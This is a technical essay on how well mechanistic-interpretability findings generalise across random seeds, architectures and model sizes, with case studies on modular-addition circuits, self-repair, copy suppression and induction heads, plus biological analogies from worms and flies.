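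Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on enough data are all modelling the same world, so their internal representations should become more alike as the networks grow larger and better. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Trott suggests that if it is right, larger models may also converge on similar mechanisms.

LaFollette and Shanks's objection about function also applies to that last step. Two networks could both represent Paris as similar to London but compute that similarity in different ways. Shared representations make shared circuits more plausible, but researchers still have to look for the circuits.

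Measuring the similarity of representations is also difficult, because large networks can look alike for statistical reasons alone. Suppose a researcher records 768 numbers from one network for each of 500 test sentences, and uses a linear formula to predict a second network's activations from them. Because the formula has more adjustable weights than there are sentences, it can almost always fit perfectly, even if the second set of activations is random noise. The researcher has to test the formula on new sentences, or compare its score with the score for unrelated activations. Otherwise, larger networks may appear to converge only because they give the formula more numbers to work with.

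Even if the hypothesis is correct, it gives only limited support to work on GPT-2 small. It predicts that large, capable models will come to resemble one another, not that a small model from 2019 already resembles them. It therefore supports extrapolating from a large open-weight model to a frontier model more than extrapolating from GPT-2 small to either.

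## How much networks differ when only the random seed changes

The weakest test of whether a finding generalises is to retrain the network with a different random seed. The two networks have the same architecture, training data, objective and optimiser, so they share every general cause a mechanism could have. If a mechanism is missing from the second network, researchers have little reason to expect it in a larger model from another company. They learn much less from finding it again, because the model they want to understand almost always differs from the one they studied in more than its seed.

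Researchers have tested the effect of changing the random seed most thoroughly on small networks that do arithmetic. These networks take little compute to retrain, and researchers can check every possible input.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 6 comes after 5. The training set held 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these by about step 1,400 but learned to add the remaining pairs only after around 10,000 steps.

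The method it learned treats numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour dial, where each hour is 30 degrees, 9 + 5 = 2 works like this:

1. The network converts each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. The angle for 9 is 270°, which gives (0, −1), and the angle for 5 is 150°, which gives (−0.87, 0.5).
2. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry, where *a* and *b* are the two angles:

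   cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

   sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle of two o'clock. The network scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*a* + *b* − *c*). The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the dial, scores −1.

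The right answer scores highest, but only by a small margin, and on a dial with 113 positions its neighbours would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles that turn at different speeds. Suppose a second circle moves 150° for each hour. It also gives the answer 2 a score of 1, but it gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.87. When the scores from both circles are added, the right answer has a total of 2, and the next-highest answers, 4 and 12, have a total of only 1.

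The speed of a circle is called its frequency. With 113 numbers there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the main network relied on five of them. Removing those five from its output reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues then trained four more networks with different seeds. All of them used the same method, but with different frequencies:

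| Network | Frequencies it relied on |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency appears in more than two of the five networks. This makes sense because the task doesn't favour any frequency over another. Since 113 is prime and the numbers are arbitrary symbols, renaming the numbers can turn any frequency into any other. The general method also formed at different times for different seeds, although all five networks finished memorising at about the same step.

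Someone who had studied only the main network could have predicted the method the other four networks used, but would have been wrong about nearly all of their frequencies.

### The pizza method

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found what looked like a different method in very similar networks. They called the method described above the clock and the alternative the pizza. In the pizza method, the network also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the positions of the two inputs. The midpoint usually falls inside the circle, where a pizza's toppings would be.

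On the twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies halfway between the centre and seven o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 1 is at one o'clock, on the same line through the centre. In fact every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, and each of the other answers has a line of its own. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to. This gives a score of

|cos((*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*a* + *b* − *c*)

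The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and it makes the method fail for numbers opposite each other on the dial. For example, 10 and 4 add up to 2, and 9 and 3 add up to 12, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. The network avoids this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In a network trained on addition modulo 59, Zhong and colleagues found that one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

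The clock method involves multiplying two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza method only involves absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore varied how much the attention pattern could depend on the input, from not at all to fully. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned the clock, with a sharp transition between them. In wider networks, the transition occurred at stronger attention. Which method a network learned therefore depended mainly on its design, and it would be a mistake to count this difference as variation between seeds.

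Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned modular addition arranged the numbers in circles, by a strict criterion. For deeper transformers, the figure was 12% or less. The other networks used lines or more complicated curves, which the study did not analyse in detail. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing this study among others. Papers that analyse only the circular networks can make the circle look more universal than it is.

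### Combining shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set in which every element can be undone. Another example is rearranging five cards, which can be done in 120 ways. Doing two of these rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as doing a single one. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to predict that single rearrangement from the other two, and used the networks to test the universality hypothesis.

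They proposed a method that works for any group. The network stores a matrix (a grid of numbers) for each shuffle, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. It multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the result with the matrix for each possible answer. Mathematicians call such a set of matrices a representation, and each group has a limited number of basic ones. The simplest interesting one for shuffles assigns +1 to those made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, which only narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 possibilities. Another uses four-by-four matrices and can identify the answer by itself. For modular addition, the basic representations are rotations of a circle, one for each frequency, so the clock is a special case of this method.

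Chughtai and colleagues analysed networks of two architectures trained on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used the same method. They also trained 50 networks on five-card shuffles, changing only the seed. These networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. The most common number was two, typically the even-odd representation and a four-by-four one. Some networks learned others as well or instead, but none learned the largest, which uses six-by-six matrices.

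Simplicity did not fully explain which representations the networks learned. Of the two representations made of four-by-four matrices, the networks more often learned the one that performs worse for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues took their results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. In their version of weak universality, networks draw on a common family of solutions, but which ones each network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

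### When researchers disagree about the same networks

This conclusion depends on identifying the right family. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the shuffling experiment exactly, with 128 networks for five cards and 100 for six, and reached a different explanation. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of +1 and −1.

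In their account, the neurons sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as the 24 shuffles that put the first card in the fifth place. A neuron adds a number that depends on the first input to one that depends on the second. Training has tuned these numbers so that they sum to zero if the combined shuffle belongs to the set, and to a nonzero number otherwise. The network can identify the whole shuffle from many of these tests.

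Stander and colleagues tested the idea by replacing each neuron's activation function with the absolute value, without retraining the network. The original function outputs zero for negative totals as well as for totals that cancel. If the network relies on cancellation, the absolute value should help, because only totals that cancel would then produce zero. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell, which the matrix explanation gives no reason to expect. Most of the evidence for matrices also fits the coset account, because activity that depends on cosets automatically looks concentrated on particular representations.

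The two explanations can imply different amounts of variation between seeds. For one family of cosets, activity was concentrated on one representation in some runs and on a different one in other runs. These are two different circuits under Chughtai and colleagues' account, but the same circuit under Stander and colleagues' account, because the neurons behave identically.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed and proposed an explanation that combined their explanations. They tested it by whether it could be used to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of answers right, without trying every input. For 45% of their networks on five-card shuffles, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, about three times faster than trying every input. The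 earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The networks differed only in their random seed, yet the proof worked this well for fewer than half of them.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock, the pizza and the cosets are all versions of one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. If a number from 1 to 12 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in all the sets. They predict that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the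 modulus, and measurements over a wide range of moduli agreed.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers then reanalysed the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They looked at the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. In the supposed clock network, these inputs formed the same flat disc as in the pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. If so, Nanda and colleagues were right about the final scores but wrong about part of the calculation that leads to them.

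The reanalysis removes a well-known counterexample to universality, partly by describing the networks more abstractly. Nearly all of them narrow the answer down with several rough remainders, fewer place the numbers on circles, and very few use frequency 14. The most abstract description is the most likely to hold for a new network, but it is also the least useful for changing that network. A researcher who wanted to disable the network's addition by ablation would still need to find its particular frequencies.

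### Seeds in language models

Language models are much harder to compare across seeds, because retraining them is expensive and researchers don't have a complete account of even one model to compare others against. They usually compare one kind of component at a time.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared individual neurons across networks with GPT-2's design that other researchers had trained from five different seeds. They recorded every neuron's activations over 100 million tokens and looked for neurons with a counterpart in each of the other networks that was active on the same text. Only 1–5% of neurons had such counterparts, though most of these neurons had a clear interpretation.

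The networks may have more than 1–5% of their features in common. If features share neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds, two networks can represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, and comparing single neurons will miss it. Still, a researcher who describes one neuron in GPT-2 small can't assume that other networks have the same neuron.

Broader measurements show more agreement. For *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained 45 new Pythia models, using nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data. Performance and the stages of learning were highly consistent across seeds, although a few runs were clear outliers. A researcher who downloaded one of the outliers could not tell that it was unusual without comparing it to the other runs.

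In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott looked for previous-token heads in models of four of these sizes, using nine seeds per size. Trott ran the 36 models on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the preceding token.

In models of all four sizes, strong attention to the preceding token appeared at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in how strong this attention was at each checkpoint. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly. But most of the checkpoints came from the first 1,000 steps, so the experiment measured later changes only coarsely.

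The heads' positions were less regular. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A researcher who found the head in one seed and checked only that layer in the others would sometimes miss it.

Previous-token heads are also an easy case. Looking back one token is simple and useful for almost any text, so training should favour it whatever the seed. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the models' predictions. Showing that a whole circuit recurs, such as the 26-head circuit for two-name sentences, would take a harder experiment, because it would have to show that each head plays the same role and passes its output to the right heads.

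### What nine seeds can show

Suppose researchers find a mechanism in all nine of the seeds they examine. Some other seeds may still lack it. If a share *p* of all seeds lacks the mechanism, the chance that nine randomly chosen seeds all have it is

(1 − *p*)⁹

When *p* is 10%, this chance is 39%, so nine successes would be unsurprising. It falls to 5% when *p* is about 28%. At the usual 95% confidence level, then, nine out of nine rules out only the possibility that more than about 28% of seeds lack the mechanism. The same calculation for other numbers of seeds gives:

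| Seeds examined, all with the mechanism | Share of seeds that could still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row describes most work on GPT-2 small. Finding a mechanism in one network shows that the training recipe can produce it, but gives almost no evidence about how often it does. Any confidence that the mechanism is common must rest almost entirely on other grounds, such as a good argument that training favours it.

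The calculation also applies to outcomes that researchers never observe. None of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned the six-by-six representation, but up to 6% of networks trained the same way might learn it.

These limits apply only to new seeds of the same recipe, not to changes in the training data, the architecture or the amount of chat training. They assume the networks examined are a random sample of what the recipe produces. Trott's 36 models are nine draws from each of four recipes. Treating them as 36 draws from one population would lower the limit to 8%, but it isn't clear what population that figure would describe.

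Researchers comparing networks trained from different seeds have to decide beforehand whether to compare the general method or details such as the frequencies each network uses. All five of Nanda and colleagues' networks used trigonometry, but only one used frequency 14.

### Differences that come from the measuring tool

Some apparent differences between networks come from the tools researchers use to study them. This is a particular problem with sparse autoencoders, which are also neural networks with their own random seeds. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of the same language model can learn different dictionaries of features.

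In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Each had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them were shared. The share varied with the type of autoencoder. Barez and colleagues report that fewer than half of the features often recur, and that common features with a clear meaning tend to be stable while rare ones vary a lot.

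One likely reason that dictionaries trained with different seeds differ is that several dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so the seed can determine which one training finds. An item that appears in only one dictionary may still correspond to something in the network, but researchers need a separate test, such as changing the activations directly, before they treat it as a feature of the network.

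Differences between autoencoders can be mistaken for differences between the networks they are trained on. Suppose a team trains one autoencoder on each of two language models that differ only in their seeds, and the two dictionaries share 35% of their items. If two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 40%, nearly all of the disagreement could come from the autoencoders rather than from the models having learned different features. The team can check by training several autoencoders on each model and comparing the overlap within a model to the overlap between models. Few studies have enough compute to do this for large networks, where training even one autoencoder takes a lot.

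Gurnee and colleagues read neurons directly, and Trott measured attention. Neither method trains anything new, so neither adds variation from a random seed of its own. Ablation and patching have no seed either, but their results depend on the sentences the researcher chooses.

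## Peculiarities of one network mistaken for general mechanisms

Retraining a network with a new seed exposes peculiarities of a single training run, but not those that come from the training data or the architecture, because every retrained copy shares them.

### A worm and a fly

Hundreds of laboratories use a strain of the roundworm *C. elegans* called N2 as their standard wild type. N2 worms spread out over a patch of bacteria and feed alone, while most wild strains feed in groups. The difference comes from a single amino acid in a nerve cell receptor encoded by the gene *npr-1*. Biologists had some reason to think both versions of the gene occur in nature, because twelve other strains, supposedly collected in the wild, had the N2 version. As late as 2012, the review *Select Neuropeptides and their G-Protein Coupled Receptors* called the two versions "natural alleles".

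By then, *Whole Genome Sequencing Highlights Genetic Changes Associated with Laboratory Domestication* (Weber, De and colleagues, 2010) had shown otherwise. N2 descends from worms that a biologist collected in Bristol, England, in the early 1950s. From 1956 a laboratory in California kept two stocks of them, one on plates of bacteria and one in liquid. One stock became N2, and the other seems to have survived as LSJ1, a strain that feeds in groups and has the social version of the gene. Either LSJ1 did not come from Bristol, or the N2 version arose in the laboratory and the twelve "wild" strains were N2 worms that someone had mixed up.

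Weber and colleagues sequenced LSJ1 and found 877 single-letter differences from N2. A line of worms accumulates about 0.27 such changes per generation, so the two lines separated about

877 / (2 × 0.27) ≈ 1,620 generations

earlier, or 18 years at four days per generation. That fits the recorded history of the two stocks, so both came from Bristol and the N2 version is a laboratory mutation. According to *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, it is absent from the more than 200 wild strains with published genomes.

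The mutation affects much more than feeding. Andersen, Bloom and colleagues (2014), in *A Variant in the Neuropeptide Receptor npr-1 is a Major Determinant*, studied N2 worms in which a small region around the gene came from a Hawaiian strain. These worms had 177 offspring on average, compared with 236 for ordinary N2. Worms with the social version avoid the oxygen level of normal air and crowd at the edge of the food, where oxygen is lower. When Hawaiian worms grew up at 10% oxygen instead of 21%, they spread out and had about as many offspring as N2. The mutation also changes how worms respond to carbon dioxide, heat, alcohol and harmful bacteria, so a biologist who studies any of these responses in N2 alone may be describing an effect of the mutation. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Changes to social feeding behaviors are not sufficient for fitness gains*, found that the mutation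 gives worms a large advantage in standard laboratory conditions, so those conditions helped to make N2 unusual.

Biologists have extensively studied how the gene *bicoid* helps lay out the fruit fly's body, but most insects lack the gene. The mother deposits its RNA at the front of the egg, and the resulting protein becomes sparser towards the back. The protein switches on dozens of other genes that lay out the body from head to tail. Without it, the embryo has no head or thorax and grows a second tail end instead. The gene arose more than 145 million years ago from a copy of another gene, according to *Twenty-seven ZAD-ZNF genes of Drosophila melanogaster*, and some other flies use unrelated genes for the same job. Beetles, wasps and midges have a similar network of downstream genes, but *Ancient mechanisms for the evolution of the bicoid homeodomain's function* explains that other proteins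 control it at the front of the embryo. A biologist who extrapolated from the fruit fly to a beetle would therefore misidentify what activates the network there, even though much of the network is similar.

Comparing N2 with reliably identified wild worms is enough to reveal its mutation, but comparing more fruit fly strains would not reveal that *bicoid* is unusual, because they all have it.

### Where a network's peculiarities come from

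An idiosyncrasy is a property of the studied network that most of the target networks lack. It can come from the training data, the training recipe, the random seed or the architecture. A researcher can find out which by changing one and keeping the others the same.

| Source | Example or suspected example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | InceptionV1's many dog detectors | train the same design on different data |
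| Training recipe | backup heads, if they come from dropout | train with and without that part of the recipe |
| Seed | the frequencies a network uses for modular addition | retrain with new seeds |
| Architecture | copy suppression, if it comes from tied embeddings | train a different design on the same data |

These tests are usually too expensive to run on language models, so researchers tend to compare existing networks instead. For example, GPT-2 small and the Pythia model closest to it in size differ in their data, their seeds and parts of their training recipe and architecture. A mechanism that appears in both probably doesn't depend on any of these differences, but if it appears only in GPT-2 small, researchers can't tell from the comparison which difference is responsible.

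### Dog detectors

InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues described a circuit in which separate neurons detect dog heads facing left and facing right, and later neurons combine them to detect heads facing either way. More than a hundred of the thousand ImageNet categories the network was trained on are dog breeds, so it scored better if it could tell a spaniel from a terrier. Someone who generalized from InceptionV1 would greatly overestimate how much of a typical image network is devoted to detecting dogs.

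Comparing InceptionV1 with other architectures also trained on ImageNet would not correct this mistake, because the same dataset would encourage them to learn about dogs too.

A better comparison is a network trained on different photographs, such as the pictures of places in Places365. Detecting dogs is much less useful for classifying places. But Olah and colleagues reported that simple features such as curve detectors form in several architectures, and in models trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet. Curve detectors are therefore not peculiar to InceptionV1's design or its training images. The method of combining left-facing and right-facing detectors might also recur, with some other object in place of dogs.

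Researchers can easily spot features that reflect ImageNet's particular choice of categories, because those categories are public. It is harder to check which of GPT-2's features reflect an unusual collection of web pages, because OpenAI never released the model's training text.

### Backup heads and dropout

Wang and colleagues ablated the three heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small and found that other heads took over the copying. They conjectured that this came from dropout, which switches off random activations at each training step. A network trained this way does better if it can work with parts missing. If the conjecture were right, the backup heads would be a product of the training recipe, and researchers should not expect them in models trained without dropout.

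In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights, trained without any form of dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the lost score.

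McGrath and colleagues concluded that they had disproved the dropout conjecture. They showed that compensation can occur without dropout, but dropout could still make it stronger in GPT-2 small. Testing this would require training the same architecture with and without dropout.

An earlier study had ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues had ablated individual heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore tested individual heads on ordinary training text, in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They first measured each head's direct effect, which is how much its own output raises the logit of the correct next token. Then they replaced that output with the head's output on unrelated text and measured how far the logit fell. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the logit falls by only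 0.2 after the replacement, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the network did better without the head.

Part of this self-repair comes from the division in the final LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything left in the stream. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the ablated head contributed 0.5. If the smaller divisor scales up the remaining 14.5 by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has changed what it does. By a rough estimate, this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda warn that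 other instances of self-repair may also be side effects of ablation, which puts the network into states that no real text would produce.

The name "backup head" has also proved misleading. On more varied text, the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names when nothing has been ablated. They also begin copying if they receive the input that normally goes to the main name-copying heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to a signal that a name is needed, and that the earlier heads usually handle it first. This explanation would not apply to every kind of head, since induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to have substitutes.

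Self-repair is therefore much more general than the dropout conjecture implied. The impression that certain heads exist only as backups was peculiar to the original study and came from looking at a single task.

### Heads that lower the right answer

The two heads that Wang and colleagues found lowering the score of the correct name could easily have been a quirk of one model or one task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined one of the two, head 10.7, on a wide range of web text. They found that its main job has nothing to do with names:

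1. Earlier parts of the network predict a word that has already appeared in the text. For instance, they predict that "All's fair in love and" will continue with "love".
2. The head attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score of "love", which makes it easier for "war" to win.

In a test of this account, removing everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the network's predictions. In the two-name task, the correct answer is a word from earlier in the text, so this usually helpful head lowers the probability of the correct answer.

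Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair in that task. Once the name-copying heads are removed, there is less copying to suppress, so the two suppressing heads reduce the correct name's logit by less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to this change.

GPT-2's tied embeddings may explain these heads. The network uses the same matrix to turn tokens into lists of numbers and to turn the final stream into logits. This could bias it too strongly toward repeating the current token, and copy suppression might counteract that bias. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate matrices and were trained without dropout. The effect was weaker there, so tied embeddings may strengthen copy suppression, but they are not necessary for it.

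Pythia also has heads that suppress copying, but their effect on the two-name task is different. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that these heads help with the task. By the time they act, both names already have high scores, and the heads mainly lower the one that has appeared more often. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they lower "John", which is the wrong answer. A researcher who expected them to lower the right name would have been wrong about Pythia.

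Tigges and colleagues also show that a head's role can depend on when training stops. In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance remained stable. A correct description of the heads at one checkpoint could therefore be wrong for the same model a little later in training.

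### When the prompts are peculiar

A finding tested on only one kind of prompt can also fail to generalise within the same network. Wang and colleagues summarised their circuit as a procedure that discards any repeated name and outputs the remaining one. All their main test sentences mention one name twice and the other once, which is exactly the case where this procedure works.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on sentences where the procedure should fail. They added "Mary was happy" before John hands over the drink, so both names appear twice. In another version they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so the correct name appears most often. They measured the logit difference for the whole network, and then for the circuit alone by mean-ablating everything outside it.

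| Mentions before the answer | Whole network | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| John 2, Mary 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| John 2, Mary 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| John 2, Mary 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The whole network still scores "Mary" higher on average in all three cases, which the simple procedure can't explain. The circuit does much better than the network on the altered sentences. This suggests that the circuit isn't faithful, because a faithful circuit should also do worse on those sentences.

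The cause is how researchers isolate the circuit. In the original sentences, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit includes the connections that detect repetition at the second "John" and leaves out the same connections at other words. When both names are repeated, the full network detects both repetitions, but the isolated circuit can detect only the repeated "John". The ablation has in effect already identified "John" as the wrong answer. For example, one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full network, but attends mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

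Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered sentences. The new circuits contained every head from the original, and the overlap in connections was 92% when both names appeared twice and 85% when Mary appeared three times. The list of heads therefore generalised well, even though the simple procedure that was supposed to describe them did not.

Comparing more networks can reveal the idiosyncrasies in the earlier table, but not necessarily this mistake. A team could find the same heads in ten models, test them all on the original sentences, and make the same mistake with each model.

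### What a paper on one network should report

Most of these mistakes would be easier to catch if papers that study a single network reported a few additional checks:

- The paper should give the exact network and checkpoint, along with anything unusual about its data, training or architecture that might have produced the finding. For GPT-2 small, this includes dropout and tied embeddings.
- The researchers should look for the mechanism in at least one network that differs in the most likely source of a peculiarity. They should decide beforehand what would count as finding it, and report which parts are missing as well as which recur.
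- They should describe what the main components do on ordinary text. This is how researchers discovered that "backup" heads also work normally and that heads which lower the right name are suppressing copying in general.
- They should test several prompt formats, including some on which the proposed explanation predicts failure, and give results for both the isolated circuit and the whole network.
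- They should compare more than one kind of ablation and report each important head's direct effect alongside the effect of removing it. A large gap between the two suggests self-repair, and a finding that appears under only one kind of ablation may come from the method.

Testing a result with new prompts and a second kind of ablation takes little computing time in a network the size of GPT-2 small. Testing it in a second network takes more work, mainly because researchers have to find the corresponding heads. Researchers who can't make that comparison can still limit their claims to the network they studied.

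## Which findings have held in larger models

A finding can replicate across new prompts, new seeds and a second small network and still fail to hold in a model a thousand times larger. Saying that it holds in the larger model can mean that the component exists there, that it works in the same way, or that it matters as much to the model's behavior. The evidence for these three claims often differs in strength, even for a single finding.

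### Induction heads

The induction circuit, the pair of heads that continues a repeated phrase, is the best-known finding to come out of toy transformers. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it works like this:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head records at "sat" that the token before it was "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" compares its query with the keys at earlier positions. The best match is "sat", because its key now contains the information "preceded by cat".
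3. The induction head copies "sat" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

When "sat" appears again, the same steps make "on" the more likely next word, and this repeats to the end of the phrase. The circuit also works on random tokens, so it doesn't rely on a stored list of common phrases.

In the two-layer networks where Elhage and colleagues found the circuit, the induction head depends on what the previous-token head has written one layer earlier. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this by changing the design so that each head could blend neighbouring keys:

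new key = *s* × key of this token + (1 − *s*) × key of the token before

The network learns the value of *s*, which lies between 0 and 1, during training. With this change a single layer is enough, and one-layer networks became much better at using earlier text, which ordinary one-layer networks never did.

Induction heads also exist in larger models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion weights, and found induction heads in all those with more than one layer. The heads formed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) also found that model size made no difference to when the heads form. Their paper, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, gives a simple equation that predicts the timing from the batch size (how much text each training step uses) and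 the context size (how much text the model reads at once).

It is less certain whether the heads work in the same way. Olsson and colleagues identified them by their behaviour because they could not work out the circuits of models with MLPs from the weights. In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copy random tokens also do more abstract matching. One helps to translate between English, French and German by attending to the other language's version of the word that should come next. The researchers thought such heads might run the same algorithm on more abstract features, but could not confirm it.

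GPT-2 also seems to produce the same behaviour in a different way. An earlier head at the second "cat" finds the first "cat" and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. GPT-2 can do this because it adds position information to the residual stream. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not, so they can't use this method. Both kinds of head would count as induction heads in a test on repeated random tokens.

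### How much induction heads matter

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its input without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning as the gap between the loss at the 50th token of a text and the loss at the 500th. When induction heads formed, the gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

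"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives causal evidence for small models, where ablating the induction heads greatly reduced the gap in loss between early and late tokens. It reports no ablations for its full-scale models and relies mainly on timing, since the heads form during the same period of training in which in-context learning sharply improves. The paper acknowledges that some other mechanism might form at the same moment.

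The strongest challenge to their proposal came from Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, who ablated heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Suppose a prompt lists ten words with their opposites and then gives "fast". To find the function-vector heads, a researcher shuffles the answers so that the examples no longer show the task, then replaces one head's output with its average from intact prompts:

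score = probability of "slow" with the replacement − probability without it

A high score means that this head alone tells the network a good deal about the task.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are easy to confuse. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced function vectors, reports that some function-vector heads in the open 6-billion-weight model GPT-J look like induction heads when the prompt contains examples, but not when it repeats random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap between the top 2% of each kind, but the top heads of one kind usually scored high on the other measure too. Ablating induction heads therefore also removes some heads that carry the task. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

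In models with more than a billion weights, ablating the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy on prompts that require learning from examples about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads lowered it substantially, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, ablating either kind had about the same effect. A researcher who had studied only that model would have correctly predicted that larger ones contain induction heads, but misjudged how much those heads contribute to learning from examples.

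The result depends on the definition of in-context learning. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as models grew. Predicting the 500th token of a web page often involves repeating names and phrases, whereas finding the opposite of "fast" requires applying a relationship to a new word.

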